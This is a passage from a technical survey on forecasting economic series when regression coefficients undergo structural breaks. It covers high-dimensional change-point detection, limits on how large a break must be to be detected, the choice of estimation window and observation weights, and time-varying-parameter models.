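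A second step, local refinement, improves each date separately. The researcher takes a window around one estimated break that extends two-thirds of the way to the neighbouring break or end of the sample on each side. For every possible date in this window, the researcher fits one set of coefficients before the date and another after it, with a group penalty that keeps or drops each predictor on both sides together. This works if the first estimates are within a seventh of the length of the shortest regime. The bound on the dating error then no longer depends on the number of breaks, and it grows with the number of signals instead of the square of that number.

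Rinaldo and colleagues simulated 600 periods with 200 predictors and four breaks. All the non-zero coefficients changed sign at each break. They measured error as the largest gap between any true break date and the nearest estimate, or between any estimate and the nearest true date. For the smallest breaks and 10 non-zero coefficients, this error averaged about 14 periods before the estimates were refined and 5 afterwards. With 20 non-zero coefficients, it averaged about 23 and 11. An earlier method, which repeatedly splits the sample in two, averaged about 62 periods.

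These conditions were easy by the standards of economic forecasting, because even with the smallest breaks the predictors explained 80% of the target's variance within each regime. To save computing time, the researchers also used the true break dates to narrow the range of lasso penalties they tried.

The break dates were less stable when Rinaldo and colleagues analysed air pollution in Taiwan, using 343 days of data and 18 predictors. Dynamic programming put the two breaks on 16 March and 1 November 2015, and refinement moved them to 15 May and 25 October. They link the refined dates to a typhoon in May and severe pollution in early November. But the first date moved by two months, and a researcher could probably have found some event to match either date.

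### Scanning covariances without a lasso

A researcher who only wants to know whether the coefficients changed may not need to estimate them. Cho and Li (2026), in *Covariance scanning for adaptively optimal change point detection in high-dimensional linear models*, instead use the product of each predictor with the target. If the predictors have mean zero and a constant covariance matrix Σ, the average of these products is Σβ before the break and Σ(β + δ) after it, where δ now stands for the new coefficients minus the old ones. The break therefore shifts the average by Σδ, and a researcher can look for this shift by comparing the average products before and after a possible break date.

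For a candidate date with k periods before it and T − k after it, their first method, McScan, computes

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(T-k)}{T}}\;\max_j\left|\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t>k}x_{jt}y_{t+1} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\le k}x_{jt}y_{t+1}\right|$$

The factor in front gives less weight to differences that rest on few observations. If the largest value over the dates searched exceeds a threshold, the researcher reports a break at the date where it occurs. McScan uses only the predictor whose average moved most, so it works best when the change is concentrated in a few predictors. QcScan squares the differences, adds them up over all predictors, and subtracts a correction for noise, which suits a change that many predictors share. OcScan runs both and reports a break if either statistic exceeds its threshold.

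These methods are fast because running totals of the products are enough to evaluate any date. The search also skips most dates by starting with a coarse grid and then narrowing the interval around the best candidate. The total computation is proportional to N times T, roughly one pass through the data. A refined version, OcScan.R, adds a single lasso-type estimate of δ and uses it to date the break more precisely.

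Cho and Li ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, including one with 300 periods, 200 predictors and either no break or a single break after period 75. OcScan detected breaks well whether few or many predictors were involved. MOSEG, which computes lasso estimates over successive stretches of data, gave many false alarms when many predictors were involved. CHARCOAL reported a break about as often when there was none as when there was one. Cho and Li used simulations to help set the constants in their own thresholds, but a forecaster cannot check in the same way whether those constants suit a particular economic data set.

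### Fitting regimes with weighted data

*Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting* (Arpino and Venkataramanan, 2026) avoids thousands of separate fits in another way. The researcher first assigns a probability to each possible break date. These probabilities determine how likely each observation is to belong to each regime. If there is exactly one break and all dates are equally likely, the probability that an observation belongs to the later regime rises linearly from 0 at the start of the sample to 1 at the end.

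The researcher then fits one regression per regime on the whole sample, using these probabilities as weights. Finally, the researcher holds the fitted coefficients fixed and chooses the break dates that minimise the total squared error. Without a penalty, the method needs more observations than predictors in the whole sample, but not in each segment. Adding a lasso penalty relaxes the whole-sample requirement.

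Each weighted fit mixes data from both regimes, so the fits understate the change in coefficients, especially when the break is recent. If the covariances are stable and a share π of a long sample lies before the break, about π² of the weight in the later regime's regression falls on data from the earlier regime. For a break in the middle of the sample, that is 25%, and the two sets of fitted coefficients differ by half of the true change. For a break 40 months before the end of a 440-month sample, it is 83%, and they differ by only about 17% of the true change. A researcher who suspects a recent break could assign more probability to late break dates, which would help if the suspicion is right.

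Arpino and Venkataramanan ran one simulation with 200 predictors, heavy-tailed errors, and breaks at 35% and 65% of the sample. The penalised version located the breaks almost perfectly in samples of 1,000 observations or more. It also did well against four other methods, including McScan, but the location errors exclude trials where a method found no break, so they need to be read alongside the number of breaks each method reported. In another design, where about 30% of the coefficients changed at each break, the unpenalised version was more accurate than McScan once there were at least 1,500 observations, which is 125 years of monthly data.

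### How large must a break be?

No method can reliably detect a break that is too small or too short-lived. Detectability depends on the number of periods in the shorter regime, m, multiplied by the squared size of the break relative to the noise. A break half as large therefore has to last four times as long to be equally detectable.

Rinaldo and colleagues show that if this product falls below some multiple of s, the number of signals, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of a break's location. Their method requires the product to exceed a multiple of s² times the number of breaks times a factor slightly larger than a logarithm. If the size of the breaks is bounded, s replaces s² in this requirement. Their theory does not establish whether any method could succeed when the product lies between the two limits.

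Cho and Li found that the limit changes form when many coefficients move. For uncorrelated predictors with a variance of 1, and with s now standing for the number of coefficients that change, detection requires m‖δ‖²/Ψ² to exceed a multiple of

$$s\,\log\left(1 + \max\left\{\frac{N\log\log T}{s^2},\ \frac{\sqrt{N\log\log T}}{s}\right\}\right)$$

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of squared changes. Ψ² is the variance of the errors or of the part of the target that the predictors explain in either regime, whichever is largest. The limit grows roughly in proportion to s until s reaches √(N log log T), then levels off at about that value. With 200 predictors and 300 periods, the turning point is near 19.

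The two scans show why the limit levels off. If a break of a given size is spread evenly over s coefficients, each carries 1/s of the squared change. McScan must detect one of these pieces against the noise in N predictors, so the total squared change required grows with s. QcScan adds up the squared differences of all N predictors, and the noise in that sum fluctuates by about √N, however many coefficients changed. Gupta and Seo's test has the same √N limit in models small enough for least squares.

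When the predictors are correlated, Cho and Li count the non-zero elements of Σ^{1/2}δ, the change in the coefficients after re-expressing the predictors as uncorrelated variables, instead of those of δ. In one of their simulations, neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.6, and a change in a single original coefficient affected all 200 elements. Economic predictors are strongly correlated, so breaks in their coefficients will often count as dense even if only one or two coefficients changed. However, the count treats large and tiny elements alike, and McScan can still work well if the break causes a large change in one predictor's covariance with the target.

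### A break near the end of the sample

The latest break usually matters most to a forecaster, and in that case the new regime is the shorter one. The earlier example has 440 months of data and 100 uncorrelated predictors, each with a variance of 1. The error variance is also 1, and the predictors never explain more than half of the target's variance, so Ψ² is 1. If the unknown constant in Cho and Li's limit is also 1, the smallest detectable changes are as follows.

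| Months since the break | Change needed if 5 coefficients move equally | Change needed if all 100 move equally |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The figures in the table depend heavily on the constant. Cho and Li prove the limit for constants up to 1/6, and using 1/6 would make every figure about 2.4 times smaller. Even then, they prove only that a test's worst-case rates of false alarms and missed breaks add up to at least 9%. Their methods could need constants much larger than 1 to detect breaks reliably.

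By the rough calculation in the previous section, discarding the data from before a break 40 months ago helps only if each of the five coefficients changed by more than about 0.36. The detection threshold in the table is 0.23. The two thresholds coincide if the true constant is about 2.5. If it is larger, some breaks would be large enough to justify discarding the earlier data but too small to detect.

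The table also shows that a dense break is almost as easy to detect as a sparse one of the same overall size. To be detected after 12 months, a break needs a square root of summed squared changes of about 0.94 if five coefficients change and 1.03 if all 100 do. A forecaster may therefore learn that the model has changed long before having enough data to re-estimate all 100 coefficients.

The guarantees for particular methods require longer waits than the detection limit. Suppose only five predictors matter and each of their coefficients changes by 0.5, which gives a squared break size of 1.25. With all constants again set to 1, the detection limit is about 8 months after the break. Rinaldo and colleagues' condition requires about 24 months in its weaker form and about ten years in its general form. McScan also skips dates very close to the ends of the sample, and its guarantee requires about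 13 months in the new regime even for a large break. These figures are useful for comparing the requirements, but they don't predict how a method would perform.

Dating a break takes more evidence than detecting one. For the same five changes, the bound on McScan's dating error is about 26 months. The refinement in OcScan.R would reduce the bound to about 5 months, but its guarantee holds only if the new regime has lasted about ten years, because the refinement relies on an accurate estimate of the change itself. Cho and Li note that nobody yet knows how accurately breaks that are only just detectable can be dated.

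The simulations provide little evidence about detecting breaks near the end of the sample. In Cho and Li's designs, the break comes a quarter of the way through the sample. The last break is followed by 150 periods in Rinaldo and colleagues' design and by at least 30% of the observations in Arpino and Venkataramanan's.

### How certain is the estimated date?

*Change point inference in high-dimensional regression models under temporal dependence* (2022) derives the approximate large-sample distribution of the error in an estimated break date, which researchers can use to build a confidence interval for the date. The result covers both breaks of a fixed size and breaks that shrink as the sample grows. Both the predictors and the errors may depend on their own past, and the method divides the data into blocks to estimate how much this dependence increases the noise.

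Arpino and Venkataramanan instead combine the researcher's initial probabilities with the fitted model to give each possible set of break dates a probability. In a simulation with 4,000 observations and 1,000 predictors, these probabilities closely matched the ones their theory implies. The theory assumes normally distributed predictors and a sample size that grows in proportion to the number of predictors.

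Other methods give intervals for the dates of changes in averages instead of regression coefficients. Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series*, construct such intervals for many breaks in many series while controlling the overall error rate. The series can change at different times, as when wildfire smoke reaches some Californian measuring stations before others. Their real-time version compares incoming data with a stable training period and raises an alarm when the difference becomes too large. A forecaster could apply this version to forecast errors to look for a location shift, but an alarm would not show which coefficient had changed.

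### Assumptions that economic series violate

Much of the theory assumes that observations are independent over time. Rinaldo and colleagues assume this for both predictors and errors, as do Cho and Li, while Lee and colleagues assume it for the errors. But economic predictors are usually persistent, and the errors of forecasts made several months ahead are correlated even when the model is right, because the forecast periods overlap.

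Persistence affects covariance scanning because the product of a predictor and the target contains the predictor's square. If a normally distributed predictor has a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9, its square has an autocorrelation of 0.81. The variance of a long average of these squares is then about 9.5 times what it would be if the months were independent. A threshold designed for independent data would be too low, and the scan would report breaks that never happened. Cho and Li note that an earlier version of McScan, designed for multiple breaks, has guarantees under serial dependence.

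Another option is to remove the series' dependence on past values before dating the break. Sun, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026) do this in *Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models* for shifts in the mean of a large set of series, each of which depends on the past of all the others. They first estimate the date from the raw data. Next, they leave out the periods around that date and estimate the dynamics from the rest with a lasso. Finally, they subtract the part of each observation predicted from past values and date the shift again. In one simulated example with 500 periods and 400 series, the break was at period 250, the first estimate was 265 and the refined estimate was 247.

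The gain from filtering depends on which series shifts. Suppose one series has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9 and the others have no persistence. If only one of the others shifts, Sun and colleagues' formulas give a bound on the dating error that is 100 times smaller after filtering, provided the researcher knows the dynamics. If the persistent series shifts, filtering brings no gain. The method also assumes that the dynamics stay the same across regimes. Their simulations suggest that it can handle moderate changes in the dynamics, but the slopes in many economic equations seem to change too.

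Normal distributions are another common assumption. Lee and colleagues assume normal errors, and Cho and Li assume normal predictors as well. Rinaldo and colleagues allow other distributions, but only those with thin tails. The extreme months of early 2020 do not fit any of these assumptions, and a few such months can dominate an average of products. In their heavy-tailed simulation, Arpino and Venkataramanan reduce this risk by using the Huber loss, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square.

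The assumption of a constant covariance matrix may be the hardest to defend. In the earlier two-predictor example, the coefficients were 2 and 0, and the correlation between the predictors fell from 0.8 to 0, which lowers the average product of the second predictor and the target from 1.6 to 0. A covariance scan would report a break even if neither coefficient had changed. The scan can also miss a real break. If a predictor's variance doubles while its coefficient halves, its average product with the target can stay the same. Methods that fit a regression on each side are less exposed to this problem, although Rinaldo and colleagues' guarantees do not cover it.

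Models that include past values of the target violate the assumption by construction. If the coefficient on last month's value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the error variance is 1, the variance of that predictor eventually rises from 1.3 to 5.3. Most macroeconomic forecasting equations contain such lags, including all 5,700 that Stock and Watson tested.

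## How much past data should be used to estimate the forecasting model?

A forecaster who has dated a structural break should often still use some data from before it, because the extra data can reduce the noise in the estimates by more than enough to offset the bias they add. The best amount of old data depends on the size of the break, which is usually hard to estimate. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into finding windows and weights that work tolerably well when the forecaster knows little about the break.

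### The trade-off for a single mean

Suppose a model has no predictors, and the target's mean shifted by d exactly m periods ago. The errors are independent with standard deviation s. The forecaster averages the m observations since the break and the last v before it. Old observations make up a share v/(v + m) of this average, so its bias is dv/(v + m), and its variance is s²/(v + m). Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the excess squared error, on top of the unavoidable s²:

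$$\frac{d^2v^2 + s^2(v+m)}{(v+m)^2}$$

With m = 10, d = 0.5 and s = 1, the excess is 0.100 if the forecaster uses no old data, 0.094 with five old observations and 0.113 with ten. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of old data in the window:

$$\frac{v}{v+m} = \frac{s^2}{2md^2}$$

Here the best share of old data is 20%, so the forecaster should add two or three old observations, which reduces the excess to 0.090. If the break were half as large, the best share would be 80%, or 40 old observations. If the formula gives a share larger than the old regime's share of the full sample, the forecaster should use the full sample.

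In this example, the MSFE falls only from 1.10 to 1.09, whereas including too much old data, such as 90 old observations, would raise it to 1.21.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the argument to regressions. They assume that the predictors are unrelated to the errors in every period, which rules out lags of the target as predictors. The best window then contains a larger share of pre-break data if the break is small, if few observations follow it, or if the errors became more volatile at the break, so that each old observation is less noisy than a new one. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, shows that pre-break data can also help when several series share a long-run relationship.

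### Choosing a window when the break is uncertain

To use the formula, a forecaster needs the date and size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann compare several methods for when neither is known. The simplest is to estimate the date and keep only later data. Their trade-off method estimates both the date and the size, and uses them to calculate the best window. Cross-validation sets aside the last part of the sample, a quarter in their simulations, and tries many starting dates for the window. For each starting date, the forecaster predicts every period in the part set aside, using only earlier data. The forecaster then chooses the starting date that gave the smallest errors.

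The forecaster can also average the forecasts from many windows instead of choosing one, either equally or with more weight on windows that recently forecast well. In the example above, a simple average of the forecasts based on the last 10, 50 and 100 observations has an excess squared error of 0.104. This is almost as low as the 0.100 from using only data from the new regime, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened. Without a break, the average's excess squared error would be 0.023, compared with 0.100 for the last 10 observations alone.

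Pesaran and Timmermann tested these methods on simulated data with one predictor and one lag of the target. In one design, the predictor's coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 after 75 of 100 periods. An equal average over windows reduced the MSFE by 21% relative to the full sample, while keeping only data after the estimated break reduced it by 14%. When the coefficient rose to 2 instead, the break was easier to date, and keeping only post-break data reduced the MSFE by 60%, compared with 44% for averaging. When there was no break, averaging raised the MSFE by 3%.

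The trade-off method usually did slightly worse than discarding the data before the estimated break. The trade-off method is best in theory if the forecaster knows the size of the break, but errors in estimating that size cancelled the gain.

### Weighting observations instead of discarding them

A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, ask which weights would minimise the MSFE. For a single break in a mean, the answer is a step: all observations in the old regime get one weight, and all those in the new regime get a larger one. This amounts to averaging the two regimes' means. If V is the number of observations in the entire old regime, the old mean gets a weight of

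$$\frac{s^2/m}{d^2 + s^2/m + s^2/V}$$

With V = 90 and the other numbers as before, the old mean gets a weight of 0.28, so each old observation counts about one twenty-fourth as much as a new one. The excess squared error is 0.072, compared with 0.090 for the best window, because 90 lightly weighted observations add less noise than two or three with full weight.

With two breaks, the latest regime may not get the highest weight per observation. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with regimes of 30, 30 and 40 periods. Expressed as shifts in a mean, the first regime is 0.5 below the current level and the second is 1.5 above it, with s = 1. The best weights per observation are about 0.0136 in the first regime, 0.0046 in the second and 0.0113 in the third. The biases from the first two regimes nearly cancel, and the excess error is less than half of what it would be using the latest regime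 alone. But this works only if the forecaster knows the sizes of both breaks quite accurately.

A forecaster who knows neither the date nor the size of a break can use robust weights, which average the best weights for each possible break date, treating all dates as equally likely. In a long sample, the leading term of these weights doesn't depend on the size of the break, so the weight on period t is roughly proportional to −log(1 − t/T), where T is the number of observations. With 100 observations, the latest ten get about a third of the total weight. An error in the assumed date affects the best weights more than an error in the size, so information about the date is more valuable.

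Pesaran and colleagues simulated the example above, with a break ten periods before the end of a sample of 100. The table shows each method's MSFE divided by that of the full-sample average.

| Method | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, true date and size | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Best weights, estimated date and size | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Only data after the estimated break | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
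| Robust weights, any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust weights, break in last quarter | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |

For the smallest break, methods that estimate the date do worse than ignoring the break, while robust weights capture about half of the possible gain. For the largest break, estimating the date is almost as good as knowing it. Knowing only that the break is in the last quarter of the sample helps a great deal at every size, so even an economist's vague judgement about when policy or behaviour changed could be useful.

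They then forecast GDP growth in nine countries from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. In an average across countries weighted by the size of their economies, robust weights reduced the one-quarter-ahead MSFE over 1994–2009 by about 10% relative to equal weights. Using only data after the estimated break raised the MSFE by 11%, and averaging over windows reduced it by less than 1%. But for forecasts four quarters ahead in 2001–06, robust weights raised the MSFE by 32%.

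### Drift and rolling windows

If the mean drifts instead of jumping, old observations become less relevant gradually. Suppose the mean takes a random step each period, and the step's standard deviation is q times that of the noise. In a long sample, the best weights are close to exponential: each observation gets g times the weight of the next one, where

$$g = 1 + \frac{q^2}{2} - q\sqrt{1+\frac{q^2}{4}}$$

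If q is 0.1, g is about 0.905 and the weights halve every seven periods. If q is 0.02, the weights halve about every 35 periods. Pesaran and colleagues simulated this slower drift with 100 observations and found that the best weights reduced the MSFE by only 0.4%. When they had to estimate g, exponential weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

Estimating g reduced accuracy much more in the GDP forecasts. Choosing the rate of down-weighting for each country by cross-validation gave a one-quarter-ahead MSFE 2.6 times that of equal weights. Using the average rate across countries instead gave an MSFE 12% below that of equal weights, but at longer horizons the average rate also did worse than equal weights.

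Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, choose the length of a rolling window assuming that coefficients change smoothly over the sample. With a window of R periods and a sample of T periods, the squared bias is then proportional to (R/T)² and the variance to 1/R. Balancing the two makes the best R proportional to T^(2/3), so a sample eight times as long calls for a window four times as long. The actual length also depends on how fast the coefficients change.

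One way to choose the length of a rolling window is to test first whether the coefficients are constant. If the test doesn't reject constancy, the forecaster uses the full sample. Otherwise, the forecaster fits a local linear regression to a longer stretch of recent data. This regression gives each coefficient a level and a trend, so it estimates the current value with less bias than a rolling window of the same length. The forecaster then chooses the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the local linear one.

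This approach allows for lags of the target and for forecasts several periods ahead, unlike the theory behind the weights above. Inoue and colleagues report that it tends to improve on conventional windows in US data, with larger gains for output growth than for inflation. They attribute the difference to less stable coefficients in the output equations.

### When is a break worth modelling?

A forecaster needs to know whether allowing for a break would improve the forecast, whereas a standard test is designed to detect whether any break occurred. In the example with 90 old observations and 10 new ones, the full-sample average is more accurate than the new regime's average if the break size d is below 0.33. More generally, the two averages are equally accurate when the squared break size equals the sampling variance of the estimated difference between the regimes.

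Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turn this condition into a test. They measure how much the break changes the forecast at the latest values of the predictors, and divide by the standard error of that change. A large change in a coefficient may be irrelevant to this month's forecast if its predictor is close to zero. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy instead of no break, so rejecting it takes stronger evidence. With a known break date, the 5% critical value is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the usual test.

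If the forecaster also has to estimate the break date, the break must be larger still. It has to exceed about 3.0 standard errors if it comes 15% of the way through the sample, 1.95 at the midpoint and 1.2 at 85%. The threshold falls partly because the search excludes dates near either end of the sample, so the estimated date is likely to be too late for an early break and too early for a late one. Dating the break too late discards useful data, while dating it too early keeps some older observations, which may help.

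Boot and Pick applied the test to 130 monthly US series, forecasting each from its own past and allowing a break only in the intercept. They used rolling windows of 120 months and made forecasts for 1970 to 2015. In models with one lag, Andrews's test found a break in 22% of windows, while theirs found one worth modelling in 10%. With six lags, the figures were 11% and 4%. The average MSFE was substantially lower when they allowed only for the breaks their test picked out than when they allowed for all those Andrews's test found.

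These results help explain why Stock and Watson found instability in so many equations but little gain from modelling it. The breaks that mattered were concentrated in certain series and periods. Some labour market and consumption series had such a break in up to 70% of windows, while prices and share prices had almost none. Around 2009, the new test found about as many breaks as Andrews's test did.

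### Mixing full-sample and post-break estimates

A forecaster can combine the two samples. Boot and Pick show that the best step weights are equivalent to a weighted average of the full-sample and post-break forecasts. The full-sample forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the squared break size divided by the sampling variance of its estimate. In the running example, ζ is 2.25, so the weight is 0.31.

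In practice, the forecaster has to replace ζ with the test statistic, which is too large on average. Even without a break, the statistic averages about 1 at a date fixed in advance, and searching for the date raises it further. The post-break forecast therefore gets too much weight. In simulations, the mixture was more accurate than the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates, but the break still had to be almost as large as before for the mixture to be more accurate than the full-sample forecast.

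Stein-type estimators also mix the two, but adjust the weight for the number of coefficients. They build on Charles Stein's discovery in the 1950s that separate estimates of three or more means have a larger total error than estimates pulled towards a common point. Here the post-break estimates are pulled towards the full-sample ones. In a simple version for k coefficients, the weight on the full-sample estimates is

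$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{k-2}{H}\right)$$

where H measures the squared distance between the two sets of estimates relative to its sampling variance. Without a break, H averages k. With 12 coefficients, H = 40 gives the full-sample estimates a weight of 0.25, and H = 12 gives them 0.83.

*New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (University of Kansas, 2022) describes a combined estimator of this type by the economist Shahnaz Parsaeian, which aims to minimise the MSFE when breaks are possible. The approach becomes more attractive as k grows. With 12 coefficients, ideal conditions and no break, the simple version above removes at least five-sixths of the extra variance that comes from discarding old data. But Stein's guarantee applies to the total error across all coefficients, so an individual forecast can still get worse.

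### What changes with many predictors

Chudik and colleagues point out that most of this work takes a short list of predictors as given. Even when the predictors are chosen in advance, having more of them can considerably change the best estimation window.

Suppose a regression has p uncorrelated predictors, each with a variance of 1, and only one coefficient changes, by d. Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for regressions then implies that, on average, the best share of old data is p times as large as for a single mean. With 40 months since the break, d = 0.5 and s = 1, the best share is 25% for five predictors and 50% for ten. With 20 predictors, the forecaster should use the full sample, however long it is. If all p coefficients change by 0.5, the bias grows with p as fast as the variance does, and the best share stays at 5%. A forecaster with 20 predictors therefore needs to know whether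 the break is sparse or dense to decide between keeping all the old observations and keeping only two.

These figures understate the excess error from short windows because they assume that observations far outnumber predictors. For normally distributed predictors and no break, the excess error of least squares is s²p/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of observations. With 30 predictors and 40 months, this is 3.3 times the noise variance, compared with 0.75 times under the simpler formula p/n.

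Having to search for the signals makes the best window even longer. Take the earlier example of 440 months, a break 40 months ago and five signals among 100 candidates, and suppose each of the five coefficients changed by 0.25. A forecaster who already knew the signals would do best with about the last 50 months. For a forecaster using the lasso, the rough error formula from earlier multiplies the variance by log 100, or 4.6, and the best window is all 440 months. If each coefficient changed by 0.5 instead, the best window would be about 42 months for the forecaster who knew the signals and 52 for the one using the lasso. The best window therefore depends much more on the size of the break when the forecaster also has to find the signals.

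Several of the methods above also become impractical. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window of at least two to three times the number of parameters, which for 100 predictors means 17 to 25 years of monthly data. The local linear regression that Inoue and colleagues use has two parameters per predictor, so it needs at least 200 observations. The simple Stein-type estimator and Boot and Pick's test both need estimates from the new regime alone. The test reduces the break to a single number, the change in the forecast, but least squares can't estimate that number with 100 unstable coefficients and 40 observations from the new regime.

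Robust weights, exponential weights and averages over windows don't require estimating the break, so a forecaster could combine them with the lasso or ridge regression. But they still use less of the information in the data. Robust weights make estimates about as noisy as using half the sample would, or 220 of the 440 months. Exponential weights with g = 0.95 are equivalent to only 39 equally weighted observations, however long the sample. That may be enough for one predictor but not for finding five signals among 100.

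The evidence for these methods comes mainly from small models. The GDP forecasts used one predictor, and Boot and Pick's application used only lags of the target. The results support using more old data than the break date alone would suggest, but they don't show which weights work best when there are many predictors.

### Windows from calm periods

A window that gives accurate central forecasts can still lead to poor estimates of the risks. Suppose large shocks arrive at random, once every 20 years on average. A ten-year window then has a 61% chance of containing none, and a 30-year window has a 22% chance. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm years and 3 in turbulent ones, a 95% forecast range based on calm years would contain the outcome in only about 49% of turbulent years.

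Even a fairly long estimation window can cover too calm a period, as Pesaran and Smith note of the Bank of England's 30-year baseline. A window chosen to match the policy regime may not contain shocks of the size that the forecasts need to account for.

Calm periods also provide little information about slopes. If energy prices barely moved in the estimation window, the estimate of their coefficient is imprecise, and this adds most to the forecast error when energy prices jump. In a regression on 40 observations with a single mean-zero predictor, estimation error adds about 2.5% of the noise variance to the MSFE when the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean, and 90% when it is six standard deviations away. Older data with larger movements in the predictor could reduce this error if the coefficient has not changed too much since.

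Weights that minimise the MSFE can understate risk if the forecaster also uses them to estimate the error variance. When only the error variance changes, Pesaran and colleagues' optimal weights are inversely proportional to it. If the variance quadruples, each observation from the calm regime counts four times as much as a new one. These weights are right for estimating the coefficients, but using them to estimate the variance would make the forecast range far too narrow. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore recommend estimating the coefficients on the full sample in this case, but the forecast error variance only on data from the new regime.

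## Can every coefficient be allowed to change gradually?

A forecaster can let every coefficient change gradually, but only by adding assumptions that keep most of the changes small. The windows and weights in the previous section discount old data at the same rate for every predictor. A time-varying-parameter regression instead gives each coefficient its own path, so one can change while another stays constant. These models have improved forecasts most for inflation and interest rates, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how the forecaster restricts the paths.

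### 20,000 coefficients and 200 observations

The standard version is a state-space model. One equation links the data to coefficients that nobody observes, and a second describes how those coefficients move:

$$y_{t+1} = x_t'\beta_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here β_t lists the N coefficients in period t, and v_t lists their random steps, with covariance matrix Q. A coefficient that follows a random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best forecast of its next value is its current one.

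With 100 predictors and 200 periods, the model has 20,000 coefficients and only 200 observations. Q adds another 5,050 variances and covariances. Without further restrictions, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data perfectly.

The random walk helps because it ties each coefficient to its own recent values. If the forecaster knows Q and the error variance σ², the Kalman filter updates the estimates one period at a time. Take a single predictor whose estimated coefficient has variance P. Drift raises this variance to R = P + Q before the next outcome arrives, and the filter then revises the estimate:

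$$\hat\beta_t = \hat\beta_{t-1} + K_t\left(y_{t+1} - x_t\hat\beta_{t-1}\right), \qquad K_t = \frac{x_tR_t}{x_t^2R_t + \sigma^2}$$

The gain K determines how far a forecast error moves the coefficient. It is large when the coefficient is uncertain and small when the data are noisy. If x is always 1, the filter eventually applies the exponential weights described earlier for a drifting mean.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate Q and σ² too. The usual Bayesian approach draws thousands of coefficient paths by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) simulation, which is slow. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, notes that this slowness has limited standard models with changing volatility to four or five variables, usually with two lags. In a model that small, apparent drift may come from a predictor the forecaster left out.

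### Forgetting factors

Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis proposed a shortcut for larger models in 2013. Instead of estimating Q, the forecaster divides the variance P by a forgetting factor φ slightly below 1:

$$R_t = P_{t-1}/\varphi$$

This method needs only one number, φ, in place of the 5,050 elements of Q, and it takes a single pass through the data instead of a simulation. If the error variance is constant, this is equivalent to weighting an observation from j periods ago by φ^j. With φ = 0.99 and monthly data, an observation from five years ago counts 55% as much as the latest one. The estimates are about as noisy as those from 199 equally weighted observations, so a forecaster with 100 predictors still needs shrinkage.

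The shortcut can go wrong when a predictor barely moves. New data then add almost no information about its coefficient, but the variance still grows by 1% a month, or 83% over five years. The next large movement in the predictor can therefore change the coefficient abruptly.

*Boosting High Dimensional Predictive Regressions with Time Varying Parameters* (Yousuf and Ng, 2019) reports that several Bayesian models with drifting coefficients, including Koop and Korobilis's, produced only slightly better point forecasts than small constant-coefficient models. The improvement in density forecasts, which assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, was larger.

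### Shrinking towards zero or towards constancy

Another approach estimates how much each coefficient drifts, using a prior that favours little or no drift. The forecaster splits coefficient j into a constant part and a deviation that starts at zero:

$$\beta_{jt} = b_j + d_{jt}$$

Korobilis (2020) explains in *High-dimensional macroeconomic forecasting using message passing algorithms* that shrinking only a coefficient's deviations to zero makes the coefficient constant, while shrinking its constant part to zero as well removes the predictor from the model.

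Global–local priors use a global scale to pull all the coefficients towards constancy and a separate local scale for each coefficient to let a few change over time. These priors usually leave small values close to zero but not exactly zero, so *Sparse time-varying parameter VECMs with an application to modeling electricity prices* (Hauzenberger, Pfarrhofer and Rossini, 2025) adds a final step that sets them to exactly zero.

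The estimated drift can depend on how the researcher fits the model. *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (2026) compares five methods on US inflation data. The intercept and the coefficient on past inflation drift most under all five, but the largest estimate of the intercept's drift is about twice the smallest. The coefficient on the Treasury bill rate is nearly constant under three methods and drifts somewhat more under the other two, one of which is MCMC.

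Dynamic variable selection goes further by letting predictors enter and leave the model over time. With 100 predictors, there are more than 10³⁰ possible subsets at every date. When Korobilis tested a model of this kind by Joshua Chan and colleagues, he could include only three factors, two lags of inflation and an intercept. Even then, the selection was limited to either one variable or all of them.

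### Korobilis's message-passing algorithm

Korobilis drops the random walk and writes the model as one large regression with constant coefficients. Each predictor has one column covering all periods, plus a separate column for each period that contains the predictor's value in that period and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient on the first column is the constant part, and the coefficients on the others are the deviations from it. With 700 months and 100 predictors, this makes 70,100 coefficients. A heavy-tailed prior pulls most of them towards zero while allowing a few to be large.

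The algorithm estimates these coefficients by repeating two steps. It first predicts each month's outcome from the current estimates and records the error and its uncertainty. It then uses those errors to find the best-fitting value for each coefficient in turn, and shrinks it according to the prior. The estimates usually settle after 10 to 100 rounds, and no round requires inverting a large matrix. The approximation is less reliable when the predictors are highly correlated, but Korobilis mainly used principal components, which are not.

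A drawback of dropping the random walk is that each deviation affects only one month. A shift that lasts five years therefore appears as 60 separate deviations, each estimated from a single observation.

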